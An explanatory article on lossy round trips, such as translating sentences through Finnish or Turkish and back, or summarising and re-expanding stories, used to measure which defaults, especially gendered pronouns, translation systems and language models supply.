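# Lossy round trips as tests of what a model assumes by default

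## What is a lossy round trip, and what can it show about a model?

A lossy round trip is a test of what a machine-learning model supplies when its input leaves something out. The tester puts a text or an image through a step that discards information, has a model restore the original form, and compares the result with the original. Any discarded detail that reappears must have come from the model or from clues that survived the loss. Researchers have run these tests mostly on language models (systems trained on large bodies of text to generate text) and used them to study gender, numerical estimates, prose style and pictures.

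*Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* (2024) gives an example of a lossy round trip. DeepL, a commercial translation service, translated "As a software engineer, she performs support tasks" into Finnish as "Ohjelmistoinsinöörinä hän hoitaa tukitehtäviä". Finnish third-person pronouns do not mark gender, so "hän" can mean "he" or "she". DeepL then translated the Finnish back into English as "As a software engineer, he takes care of support tasks."

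The original English sentence, x, is translated into a Finnish intermediate, z, and the reconstruction step translates z back into English as x′. Information is lost because different inputs can produce the same intermediate. *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests* (Treude and Hata, 2023) notes that "she is a software engineer" and "he is a software engineer" both become "hän on ohjelmistoinsinööri". It was the first study to put these software tasks through Finnish. No translator can recover the original pronoun from that Finnish sentence alone, but English normally needs one, and whatever the model writes there is its default.

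Round trips usually lose more than the tester intended. This one also changed the verb, because Finnish "hoitaa" can mean handle, manage or look after, which left the choice of English verb open, though few people would care which one came back.

A round trip can reveal a default only through a detail that is missing from z. If the sentence had named the engineer as Maria, the name would have survived the translation into Finnish and "she" would probably have come back, which would show that DeepL can use a name. Sometimes z loses a detail but keeps a residual cue, which is evidence about the detail that doesn't settle it. The kind of work a sentence describes can be a residual cue, as can the surrounding text. Treude and Hata found that a sentence sent to DeepL alone always came back with "he", but the same sentence in a shuffled list of tasks sometimes did not.

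Leaks can also be accidental. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) describes a round trip with a different aim, to see how much survives. One model turns an algebraic expression into a short word problem, and another recovers the expression from the words. A rule-based guard throws out any word problem that still contains mathematical notation, but any leak it misses makes the trip look more faithful than it was. In a test of defaults, the same leak would make copying look like an assumption by the model. For pronouns, an easy check is to run both the "she" version and the "he" version through the first step. If the two intermediates match word for word, nothing about the original pronoun has leaked, and any remaining cues are in the rest of the sentence.

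The best-known lossy round trip translates a text into a genderless language and back. In summary and expansion, a model has to rebuild a full text from a shortened one and invent whatever the summary left out. Paraphrase roughly keeps the content but discards the wording, which reveals the model's preferred phrasing. A trip from image to caption and back makes an image generator supply the faces, colours and backgrounds that the caption left out.

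How the first step discards information matters as well as how much it discards. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) shortened passages of BBC text, some by deletion and some by summary, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash restore them. Even when the target was nine tenths of the original length, the passages restored from summaries resembled the originals less closely than those restored after deletions. This is probably because deletion leaves the remaining words as the author wrote them, and those words are good cues to the missing words nearby.

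### Two older uses of the same device

Psychologists ran chains like this on people long before there were models to test. Frederic Bartlett described the method, called serial reproduction, in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person read a story and wrote it out from memory, and each later person did the same with the previous person's version. People lost details by forgetting and reconstructed the story by retelling it. According to Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, Philippe's 1897 work inspired the experiments. Bartlett was interested in culture. The introduction to his chapter on the method, reprinted in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), describes how rumours, stories and designs pass from person to person until they settle into a form conventional for the group.

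Bartlett chose folk tales such as "The War of the Ghosts" partly because they came from a society very different from his participants' own and he expected much in them to change as people retold them. Starting the software sentences with "she" works similarly, because a default is easiest to see when the input differs from it.

That choice of material limits what the results show. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that textbooks, and at times Bartlett himself, inflated his mixed evidence into the claim that remembering always distorts. One woman could still produce two of the names in "The War of the Ghosts" about a decade after reading it for him, and Bartlett conceded that the experimental conditions favoured abbreviation. On his theory, people transform material that clashes with their expectations but can be made to fit them, and other material should persist with little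 change. So a chain that starts from strange stories will overstate how much people rewrite in general. Likewise, a translator's change from "she" to "he" is evidence of how it fills one kind of gap, but says very little about its accuracy elsewhere.

The other ancestor is back-translation, a way to check translations. One bilingual person translates a questionnaire, a second translates it back without having seen the original, and a researcher, who need not know the other language, compares the result with the original. Others had used the technique earlier, but *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) did the most to spread it. Brislin had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, covering ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays of varying content and difficulty. He also warned that a back-translation can match the original even when the first translation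 is bad, because the second translator may have repaired it. Such repairs are a problem when checking a questionnaire because they hide errors, but they are what a test of defaults is meant to find.

### Why one trip gives a posterior

A model's prior, in the sense used here, is the set of probabilities that its behaviour implies for the possible answers before it sees any evidence about the case. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the evidence has been taken into account. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, write h for a hypothesis and d for the data, and relate the two by Bayes' rule:

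p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is the prior, p(h | d) is the posterior, and p(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. In a round trip through Finnish, h is the missing gender and d is any evidence about it that remains in z.

Suppose a model's prior is 0.8 for "he" and 0.2 for "she", and the Finnish sentence contains a residual cue that is three times likelier if the person is a woman. Then the posterior for "she" is

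(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43

A tester who ran the trip many times, found "she" in 43% of the outputs and reported that figure as the model's prior would be out by a factor of more than two. Working back to 0.2 requires knowing how strong the cue was, and for a natural sentence hardly anyone does. The count alone fits many combinations: a prior of 0.43 with no cue at all, a prior of 0.2 with a cue of strength three, or a prior of 0.07 with a cue of strength ten. A single trip therefore reveals a posterior, which equals the prior only when the intermediate holds no evidence either way. (Repeating the trip in a chain can bring out the prior itself, if the model meets certain conditions.)

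Researchers can treat some details as either evidence or background. For example, the phrase "as a software engineer" is evidence about gender if the prior is about people in general, but part of the background if the prior is about software engineers. Either choice works, but studies that choose differently measure different priors.

### Sampling and picking the likeliest word

The 43% figure applies only if the model samples, drawing each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Many systems pick the likeliest word instead. With 0.57 for "he" and 0.43 for "she", such a system writes "he" every time, just as it would with 0.99 and 0.01. An unbroken run of "he" therefore shows that the posterior for "he" is above one half, but not how far above. Repeating the same input adds no information. Treude and Hata got varying pronouns by reshuffling the list of tasks a hundred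 times, so their percentages describe how the pronoun varies with the surrounding text, not the probabilities DeepL assigned to one sentence.

Most language models have a temperature setting, T, that moves them between sampling from their probabilities and always picking the most likely word. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. The model in the example writes "she" 43% of the time at T = 1, 36% at T = 0.5, and about 5% at T = 0.1, and this share approaches zero as T does. Zhu and Griffiths kept GPT-4 at a temperature of 1 because their method needs samples from the posterior.

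The effect on real translations can be large. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial translations as it searches for the most probable complete one. In translations from German into English, the sampling system produced "she" in 35% of the places where the reference translation had it, and the beam-search system did so in 4%. Some of this gap may come from a difference in training, because Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data to match the two systems on a standard quality score.

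Their fully trained models moved in the same direction, though, towards the more frequent pronouns. Search pushed English output towards male pronouns, which were more common in the English training text, and German output towards "sie", which is more common than "er" because it also means "they" and "you".

### What a filled-in detail may reflect

Even a clean measurement of the posterior doesn't show why the model favours "he". The pronoun may reflect a belief that most software engineers are men, a writing convention, a habit picked up in training, or a guess at what the user wants. These causes can also act together.

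Comparing a model's output with real statistics can partly separate belief from convention. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) started from the intermediate text, using 1,827 sentences in Basque, which has no grammatical gender. They had 15 systems translate the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of those systems translate them into French as well. They then compared the gender of each occupation in the output with employment figures for the Basque Country. In Spanish, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the figures best, with a correlation of 0.49, while a small Llama model had a correlation of 0.07. Yet every system overproduced masculine forms, most consistently for "housekeeper", an occupation that is 96.5% female in the figures.

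The two findings are compatible, because a surplus of masculine forms that is equal across all occupations doesn't affect a correlation. A system can rank jobs by gender roughly as the labour market does, which looks like a belief, and still add masculine forms to every job, which looks like a convention. Murillo and colleagues attribute the surplus to the frequency of masculine forms in the training data and to their role as the unmarked default in Spanish and French.

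English has a weaker version of the same convention. *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* objects to reading every "he" as male, since older prose uses the word for a person of unknown gender, as in "He who hesitates is lost", and models have presumably learned from plenty of it. By that argument, only "she" clearly indicates one gender. The objection is persuasive for proverbs and rule books, but less so for a sentence about one particular engineer at work, because most readers today will picture a man, whatever led the model to write "he".

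Invented names are useful for seeing training habits because nobody would mistake them for beliefs. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found the same few names recurring, including Elara and Elias. When no steps were taken to prevent this, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. They also cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one such pattern, an Elias paired with a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of a single open model. (Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers shape how it responds.)

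Post-training can also exaggerate an existing preference. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes a common form of post-training whose ideal result multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favors higher reward, and then rescales. Suppose a model writes one option 60% of the time and another 40%. If the first option has the higher reward and β times the difference is 2, the split becomes 92 to 8. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, the trained model produces the majority's choice far more often than the majority's share would warrant. So even with perfect sampling, the frequencies of a post-trained model's responses may not represent degrees of belief. This narrowing is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse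 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models on some datasets are more varied than the text they should match.

Developers sometimes set a system's default by adding a rule. During 2023, DeepL began to write "he or she" in many places where it had earlier written "she", and *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* suggests that a newly added heuristic may have caused the change.

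The remaining kind of default is a guess at what the user wants. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. This kind of default should change as soon as the context supplies the missing fact, so we can test for it by adding the fact and seeing whether the output changes.

A default that does not change is harder to interpret. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of various cultural-value questions, such as individualism against collectivism. As training went on, the models became less likely to follow instructions to take the other side. In most failures, the models also could not recognise which answer belonged to the other side, and few failures were outright refusals. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to follow these instructions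 but changed the default little.

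## Which gender do models supply after a genderless language?

The earliest tests used only the second half of the trip, from a genderless language into English. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) credit Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan with identifying bias in machine translation in a 2017 paper on how software picks up human-like biases from ordinary text. In a 2018 case study, Prates, Avelar and Lamb found occupational stereotypes in Google Translate's output. Google later began offering feminine and masculine translations side by side.

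Offering alternative translations helps users but hides the default from testers. At the time of *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*, though, Google offered alternatives for translations into English but not into Swedish, where the default still showed. The default also shows when a program sends text to a translation service in bulk, because the program has to get one version back.

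### DeepL through Finnish

Treude and Hata used DeepL because Google Translate gave both gendered versions and ChatGPT added disclaimers. They took 56 software tasks from an earlier catalogue, wrote each one as a sentence about "she" and put "As a software engineer" in front. Without that prefix, a task such as "accepts changes" could mean something quite different, and the prefix itself was unchanged after translation into Finnish and back. They ran the list 100 times in shuffled order, which gave 5,600 outputs.

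DeepL wrote "he" in 4,490 of them, or 80.2%. It restored the original "she" four times. Nearly all the rest had "he/she" or "he or she".

The share of "he" varied widely by task. "Tests" and "learns" came back with "he" every time, "accepts changes" 88% of the time, "submits changes" 51% and "elicits requirements" 6%. Treude and Hata suggest that eliciting requirements may involve talking to customers, whereas classifying them (88% "he") need not, and that models link "she" with communication. But "helps others" is an exception to this pattern, with "he" in 91% of runs.

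Their title, *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, also overstates the finding. The sentence about eliciting requirements came back with "he/she" 51 times, "he or she" 43 times and "he" 6 times, but never with "she" alone. The data support only a contrast between tasks for which DeepL writes "he" and tasks for which it often leaves the gender open.

### Five intermediate languages

In October 2023, Barclay and Sami ran the same sentences through all five DeepL languages with suitable pronouns. *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* gives the counts below, with the two combined forms added together here. Each column totals 5,600.

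| Pronoun in the output | Finnish | Estonian | Hungarian | Turkish | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4,540 | 3,030 | 325 | 38 | 5,595 |
| she | 3 | 186 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| he/she, he or she | 1,047 | 2,352 | 342 | 454 | 4 |
| you | 2 | 0 | 712 | 753 | 0 |
| they, it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| none | 6 | 32 | 4,215 | 4,353 | 0 |

Every input had "she", and 197 of the 28,000 outputs did, all but 11 of them by way of Estonian.

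The count of "he" ranges from 38 to 5,595, but these counts don't show that Turkish makes DeepL less biased, because 78% of the trips through Turkish produced no pronoun to count. Turkish and Hungarian often omit a subject pronoun because the verb already shows the person, which probably explains most of the missing pronouns. Barclay and Sami suspect that sentence structure also contributes.

The languages still differ widely after excluding outputs without a gendered or combined pronoun. Among the rest, "he" makes up 99.9% for Indonesian, 81% for Finnish, 54% for Estonian, 48% for Hungarian and 8% for Turkish, though the Turkish and Hungarian shares come from a small and possibly unusual minority of outputs. So the same sentences and the same company's translator can produce very different shares of "he", depending on the intermediate language. The cause could be grammar, the training text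 for each language pair, or a rule that DeepL applies only to some pairs, and the outputs alone aren't enough to determine which. A percentage from one intermediate language therefore describes only that language pair in that system. For all five languages, "she" is rare and much less common than "he".

Context also affects whether a model supplies a pronoun. In an earlier trial through Finnish, Barclay and Sami left out the phrase "As a software engineer" and got back fragments, often with no pronoun.

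Models can default to the masculine even when the source language is not genderless, and they can gender people even when rewriting English as English. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, tested 21 systems from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, where adjectives usually show gender. They paired sentences that settle a person's gender with near-identical ones that leave it open. For example, "you're stubborn", said to "him", describes a man, while "I'm stubborn", said to him, leaves the speaker's gender open. Most systems used more masculine adjectives when the gender was open. No system's share of neutral wording moved by more than three percentage points in these cases. Five systems did use more neutral wording, each in one language, when the source deliberately used singular "they". The largest rise was from 22% to 40%,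 for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic.

The first step of the trip could add its own bias if systems translated sentences about women less well. Murillo and colleagues checked this for Basque with matched masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences. Most differences in quality were small and not significant. Batua, a commercial service, scored higher on the masculine Spanish sentences by both quality measures, while Meta's NLLB-200 scored higher on the feminine English ones by one of them. So at least for Basque, the large effect is in the second step, where the system has to choose a gender.

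### Measuring how much the pronoun varies

Barclay and Sami didn't want to treat every "he" as evidence of bias, so they measured how often the pronoun changed between repeated translations of a sentence. Their measure is the unalikeability coefficient, or UC, which Perry and Kader had proposed for data that fall into categories. It is the share of all pairs of outputs in which the two outputs differ. For n outputs, of which n₁ have the first pronoun, n₂ the second and so on,

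UC = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

Treude and Hata's data for "submits changes" make a convenient example. The 100 outputs had "he" 51 times, "he or she" 26 times and "he/she" 23 times. A hundred outputs form 4,950 pairs, and the number of pairs that differ is

51 × 26 + 51 × 23 + 26 × 23 = 3,097

so UC = 3,097 / 4,950 ≈ 0.626.

The coefficient reaches 1 only if all 100 outputs differ. Barclay and Sami used seven categories, including "no pronoun", so the highest possible value is 0.866. They divide by 0.866 so that an even spread over all seven categories scores 1. "Submits changes" then scores 0.72, the highest of the 56 sentences in that dataset.

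The mean adjusted scores were 0.30 for Finnish, 0.38 for Turkish, 0.40 for Hungarian, 0.52 for Estonian and 0.002 for Indonesian. Sentences with the same main verb tended to have similar scores. Barclay and Sami compared the nine verbs that occurred in at least two sentences and found significant differences between verbs for Finnish, Estonian and Turkish, though not quite for Hungarian (p = 0.077).

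The paper concludes that the verb drives uncertainty about gender. If so, its effect differs by language. Sentences with "write" averaged 0.11 through Finnish and 0.59 through Estonian. "Perform" was the most variable verb in Finnish, at 0.62, but scored only 0.28 in Turkish. No verb appeared in more than five sentences, and the significance test treats the sentence scores as independent although they come from the same shuffled lists.

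### Did DeepL change in 2023?

Barclay and Sami compared Treude and Hata's March 2023 results for Finnish with their own from June and October. By their count, "she" appeared 240 times in March, 244 times in June and 3 times in October. "He or she" did not appear in March or June but appeared 234 times in October. They attribute this change to a new rule in DeepL.

The adjusted variation scores hardly changed between March and October. Across the 56 sentences, the two months' scores had a correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.09 for the counts of "she". Barclay and Sami took this as a sign that their measure could stay stable when the system under test changed.

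The change, however, is probably a counting error. Treude and Hata's own table for March has 4 cases of "she" and 236 of "he or she", which together make the 240 that Barclay and Sami list under "she". For the sentence "elicits requirements", Barclay and Sami report "she" 43 times in March, where Treude and Hata list "he or she" 43 times and "she" not at all. The later count of the March data most likely put "he or she" under "she". The June figures are consistent with the same mistake, but there is no second table to check them against.

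With the March figures corrected, DeepL barely changed in seven months:

| Pronoun, through Finnish | March 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| he | 4,490 | 4,540 |
| he/she | 842 | 813 |
| he or she | 236 | 234 |
| she | 4 | 3 |

The correlation of 0.94 depends only on whether two outputs differ, so mislabeling one category barely changes it. The high correlation is good evidence that the test gives repeatable results on a stable system, which Treude and Hata had not established, but not that the score holds up when a system changes. The correlation of 0.09 doesn't show that pronoun counts are unreliable, because it compares "he or she" in March with "she" in October.

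### Does variation measure bias?

A sentence that always comes back with the same pronoun has a coefficient of zero, whether that pronoun is "he", "she" or "they". Barclay and Sami accept that the coefficient cannot identify a particular bias and treat it as a sign of how sensitive a sentence is to the choice of pronoun.

Even that is doubtful, because the coefficient counts differences that have nothing to do with gender. "He/she" and "he or she" mean the same thing, but a pair with one of each counts as different. In the March data, merging the two spellings cuts the score for "elicits requirements" from 0.56 to 0.11, and the score for "submits changes" from 0.63 to 0.50. The two sentences look similar under the original categories, but DeepL left the gender open almost every time for "elicits requirements" and about half the time for "submits changes". The Turkish scores have a related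 problem, since much of the variation there is between "you" and no pronoun.

A better test would group outputs by gender and compare each ambiguous sentence with a clear one. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos do both in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), for translations from English into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. In one of their examples, a mechanic called to say that "he", "she" or "they" had completed the repair. They argue that a good system should be confident about the mechanic's gender in the first two versions and uncertain in the third.

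They draw 128 random translations of each sentence and measure the uncertainty as entropy, which is zero if every translation has the same gender and highest if the genders are evenly split:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of translations with each gender. (They also use versions of entropy that group translations by meaning.) They then compare the clear and the ambiguous sentence:

ΔH = (H_clear − H_ambiguous) / average of the two

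A negative value is the desired result. A system that split 95 to 5 on the clear sentence and 80 to 20 on the ambiguous one would score about −0.86. In tests of two older translation models, OPUS-MT and M2M100, getting the gender right in clear sentences did not guarantee the expected uncertainty in ambiguous ones. A method for removing bias also had separate effects on the two kinds of sentence.

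Entropy is the same for 80% "he" and 80% "she", so a tester also needs the plain counts. It is harder to decide what an unbiased result would be. Staliūnaitė and colleagues want an even split when the gender is open, while Murillo and colleagues compare the output with employment figures, which are uneven for most jobs. An even split seems the better standard for a sentence about one unknown person, because nothing in the sentence justifies a guess. Employment figures are more useful for testing whether a model has learned the facts about an occupation. Singular "they" would avoid the guess, but DeepL used it twice in Barclay and Sami's 28,000 outputs.

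### Can "he" mean anyone?

DeepL's outputs give some support to Barclay and Sami's objection that a generic "he" need not mean a man. When sentences are translated into Finnish and back, "he" alternates with "he/she" and "he or she" but almost never with "she". If the pronoun reflected an assumption about the engineer's gender, "she" should appear more often in the sentences where "he" is least common. The pattern looks more like a choice between older and newer ways of referring to an engineer whose gender is unknown.

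A pronoun that a writer intends as generic may still make readers think of a man. Redl, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Male bias of a generically intended masculine pronoun*, tracked the eye movements of 120 Dutch speakers reading sentences such as "Everyone was putting on his shoes". The generic "his" produced a male bias, but only in male readers and only where the context carried no stereotype. At least in Dutch, then, the effect is narrower than critics of generic "he" often assume.

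The objection doesn't apply if the sentence names one man and one woman. A Turkish text might say that Sally and Adam are rivals and then that "o" runs faster, where "o" can mean either of them. If the English translation uses "he", the pronoun refers to Adam.

Zahraei and Emami's test has 3,950 items in six genderless languages: Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. GPT-4 wrote most of the English originals, and four people wrote the other 514. Google Translate produced the first translations into the genderless languages, and native speakers corrected them. In 1,593 items a stereotype might influence the choice of gender, in 790 the gender is open, and in 1,567 the context determines it. Zahraei and Emami then had six systems translate the items into English, so the test is one-way.

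In the items open to stereotype, Google Translate wrote "he" in 75% of outputs and "she" in 19%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote "he" in 60%, "she" in 22% and "they" in 13%. Zahraei and Emami conclude that all the systems preferred masculine pronouns, but the smaller of two NLLB models wrote "he" and "she" almost equally often, in 47% and 46% of outputs. The larger one wrote "he" in 68% and "she" in 27%.

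The ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns also varied with the subject:

| Subject of the sentence | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 5.90 | 4.27 |
| Traditionally masculine | 5.42 | 4.79 |
| Professional success | 4.25 | 3.18 |
| Physical ability | 3.59 | 3.35 |
| Feminine traits | 2.77 | 1.52 |

In these systems at least, the choice of pronoun seems to reflect both a general preference for the masculine and a stereotype. "He" leads even for feminine traits, which points to the general preference. Its lead is two to three times as large for leadership, which a general preference can't explain.

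Items whose context settles the person's gender show how readily each system drops its default when given evidence. The correct answers split almost evenly between "he" and "she". GPT-4 wrote "he" in 54% of outputs and "she" in 44%, and got 89% of the items right. Google Translate wrote "he" in 85% and got 55% right, so it often wrote "he" even when the context pointed to the woman. GPT-4 still sometimes erred when a stereotype conflicted with the context. Given an uncle who is an astronaut and an aunt who is a chef, both systems wrongly used "she" for the person preparing food in zero gravity.

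Training can largely remove the default. After Zahraei and Emami trained mBART-50, an open translation model, on part of their data, it used a neutral pronoun in 93% of the stereotype items in the test set, up from under 1%. Its English was sometimes odd ("One runs faster"), and its general translation quality fell slightly.

### Tests on newer systems

*WinoTR* (Albayrak, 2026) covers later models, though again it tests translation in only one direction. It used DeepL, Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate Turkish sentences about 40 occupations into German and Spanish. When the Turkish gave no sign of gender, the systems translated stereotypically female occupations as feminine only 17.3% of the time, with rates for individual systems between 16.5% and 18%.

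The true figure may be somewhat higher. Albayrak could not reliably label the gender in about 43% of the outputs, and the procedure assigned the masculine when every word-matching method failed. The list of stereotypes also came from an English test and may not suit Turkish. Editor, tailor and writer count as female occupations on that list, but none came out feminine.

Albayrak also added the Turkish word for "man" or "woman" to some sentences. The systems followed the stereotype in 75.4% of cases when the word agreed with it and in 50.7% when the word went against it. This gap of 25 points shows that the systems responded to the cue. How well they should have responded is less clear, because in some of the sentences "the woman" could be either of the two people mentioned. Overall, sentences with a gender word matched the stereotype 63.0% of the time, against 62.9% for those without one.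 Albayrak reads this tiny difference as evidence of a built-in prior that persists regardless of the input. But the two kinds of cue have opposite effects, so their average would stay close to the rate without a cue if they are about equally strong.

Murillo and colleagues tested more recent models on translation from Basque, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Their score for excess masculine forms is 0 when a system uses the masculine as often as employment figures predict, and 1 when it does so twice as often. For "housekeeper" in Spanish, the score across all systems was 23.4. Since 3.5% of housekeepers in the figures are men, about 85% of the translations were masculine. GPT-5 was among the more faithful systems for this word, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek were among the least faithful. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated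 as feminine.

Developers have released stronger models since then, and higher scores on general benchmarks are a poor guide to which gender these models would supply, given how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation quality, runs full round trips on new models. Each model translates English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request with no other context, back into English. The benchmark scores how well the result matches the original, so the score reflects the quality of both translations together. Counting pronouns in its outputs for genderless languages would be an easy way to keep the gender results up to date.

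### How Finnish and Turkish speakers read the pronoun

All these tests rely on the intermediate leaving gender open, and grammatically it does. Genderless languages have some words that show gender, such as Basque "andereño" for a female schoolteacher and "maisu" for a male one, but a tester can avoid those. A harder problem is that speakers may not take the pronoun itself as neutral.

Renström and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gender-Neutral Pronouns Really Neutral?*, tested whether the Finnish and Turkish pronouns bring men to mind more readily than women. They found a male bias in both languages. The country's level of gender equality made no difference, but comparing only two countries gives weak evidence about its influence.

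The problem also occurs outside genderless languages. *Reducing a Male Bias in Language* describes experiments with 417 students in Sweden and 411 participants in the United States. Established neutral wording, such as "the applicant" or singular "they", still carried a male bias. Paired forms such as "he/she" removed it, as did newly created pronouns such as Swedish "hen". This evidence suggests that DeepL's "he/she" keeps women in the reader's mind better than "they", which DeepL almost never uses.

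The intermediate text in a round trip can therefore lack grammatical gender and still suggest a man. Part of the reason could be how people write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Finnish writers reveal gender in some other way, perhaps with a name or a word like "woman", for one woman in five but only one man in twenty. Starting from even odds, a sentence with only "hän" would then be 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19 times as likely to be about a man as about a woman. A translator that had learned this from Finnish text would put the probability of a man at only 54%, far short of the 81% "he" that DeepL produced through Finnish. A cue of this kind would have to be much stronger to explain DeepL's output by itself.

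If Finnish readers picture a man when they read "hän", a translator that writes "he" may be reproducing their bias. It still adds a stated gender, since a Finnish reader can revise the picture later, whereas the English "he" specifies a man. Having bilingual people translate each of DeepL's Finnish sentences into English would help separate the speakers' bias from DeepL's own. If they also wrote "he" for testing and "he or she" for eliciting requirements, DeepL's pattern would match how people translate Finnish. If they used one form throughout, the differences between tasks would come from DeepL.

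## What do models add when they summarise, rewrite or expand a text?

Grammar determines what a text loses when it is translated into Finnish and back, whereas the model that writes a summary chooses what to leave out. A model that later expands the summary may have to supply names, places, reasons and an ending as well as a pronoun. Summary and expansion can therefore expose many more defaults than translation can, but the results are harder to interpret because either step may have introduced a change.

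### How to run the test

The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick a text and list its details in advance, such as the people, their genders, the numbers, places, dates and reasons.
2. Have a model summarise the text to a fixed length, and check which details the summary still contains.
3. In a fresh session, give a model only the summary and ask for a text as long as the original.
4. Mark each listed detail as returned, vanished or replaced, and note anything in the expansion that has no counterpart in the original.

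All three texts in this example are invented. The original reads: "On Tuesday the pharmacist in Leith closed early because her daughter had a fever. She asked Mr Okafor, the baker next door, to take in forty boxes of vaccine at four o'clock. He forgot, and the boxes spoiled."

The summary, limited to twenty words, reads: "A pharmacist closed early for a family emergency. A neighbour forgot to take in a delivery, which spoiled."

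The expansion reads: "Sarah closed her pharmacy early on Friday when her mother fell ill. Her neighbour Tom promised to take in a delivery of medicines but got caught up at work and forgot. Everything spoiled. Sarah forgave him."

| Detail | Original | Summary | Expansion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's gender | woman | open | woman | returned |
| Neighbour's gender | man | open | man | returned |
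| Who was ill | daughter | someone in the family | mother | replaced |
| Day | Tuesday | missing | Friday | replaced |
| Neighbour's name | Mr Okafor | missing | Tom | replaced |
| Town | Leith | missing | missing | vanished |
| Number of boxes | forty | missing | missing | vanished |
| Why he forgot | not given | missing | busy at work | invented |
| Ending | not given | missing | she forgave him | invented |

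The two genders that match the original may match by luck, since the model may have written "she" because it writes "she" for most pharmacists. Running the same story with a male pharmacist would settle this, because if both versions had the same summary, the model would usually get the pharmacist's gender wrong in one of them. The replaced details are clearer evidence of defaults, although the remaining clue "family emergency" had already narrowed the choice of patient. One expansion is also only one sample, so a tester needs many expansions of many texts before calling Friday or Tom a default.

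A model that has to expand twenty words into two hundred must invent something, so a count of inventions means little unless the tester fixes and reports the output length.

The summary may also favour some details over others. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku rewrote solutions to competition mathematics problems as succinctly as possible, stripping out phrases such as "Let us consider", which a language model predicts easily. The rewritten solutions were 3.6 times shorter, and each character carried nearly twice as much information. If summaries of ordinary prose work the same way, they will tend to drop details that a model would predict easily and keep the surprising ones. A summary of a story about a male nurse might well keep the word "male". The expansion would then get his gender right, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had no default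 gender for nurses. Testers can avoid this problem by writing the summaries by hand or checking them for such details.

Few published studies run this test, and only one large one seems to have deliberately reduced texts to something like a summary and then expanded them again. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash reduce 10,272 human short stories to writing prompts, then had five models write each story again from its prompt. They wanted to tell human fiction from machine fiction, but their design is also a lossy round trip.

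Two other studies come close. *Which questions should I answer?* (2024) includes a 50-word summary of an article, which GPT-4 expanded to between 230 and 250 words, but GPT-4 still had the article, so nothing was lost. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* restores texts after deleting parts of them. It also includes summaries, but scores them directly without having a model expand them, so their low scores don't show how well a model could restore a text from its summary.

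The remaining studies each cover one half of the round trip. Studies of summarising show what a model leaves out of the intermediate text or adds to it, while those of rewriting and expansion show what it fills in when its input leaves a gap.

### Rewriting messages that leave gender open

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the everyday request to rewrite a message. They had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts, averaging 66 words. Each text identifies its main person by a name, occupation, title or kinship term such as "husband". That word is stereotypically male, female or neither, and the text refers to the person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun. The writers could use slang, sarcasm, emojis and broken grammar, so most of the texts read like real messages.

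In late April 2025, the team gave every text to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with two separate prompts, one asking for a journalistic style and the other for a more humorous version. An automatic grader built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the pronouns in the results, and the team checked its labels by hand. A rewrite was allowed to keep the original pronouns, use neutral ones or use none, but not to change a person's gender or add a gendered pronoun that the input lacked.

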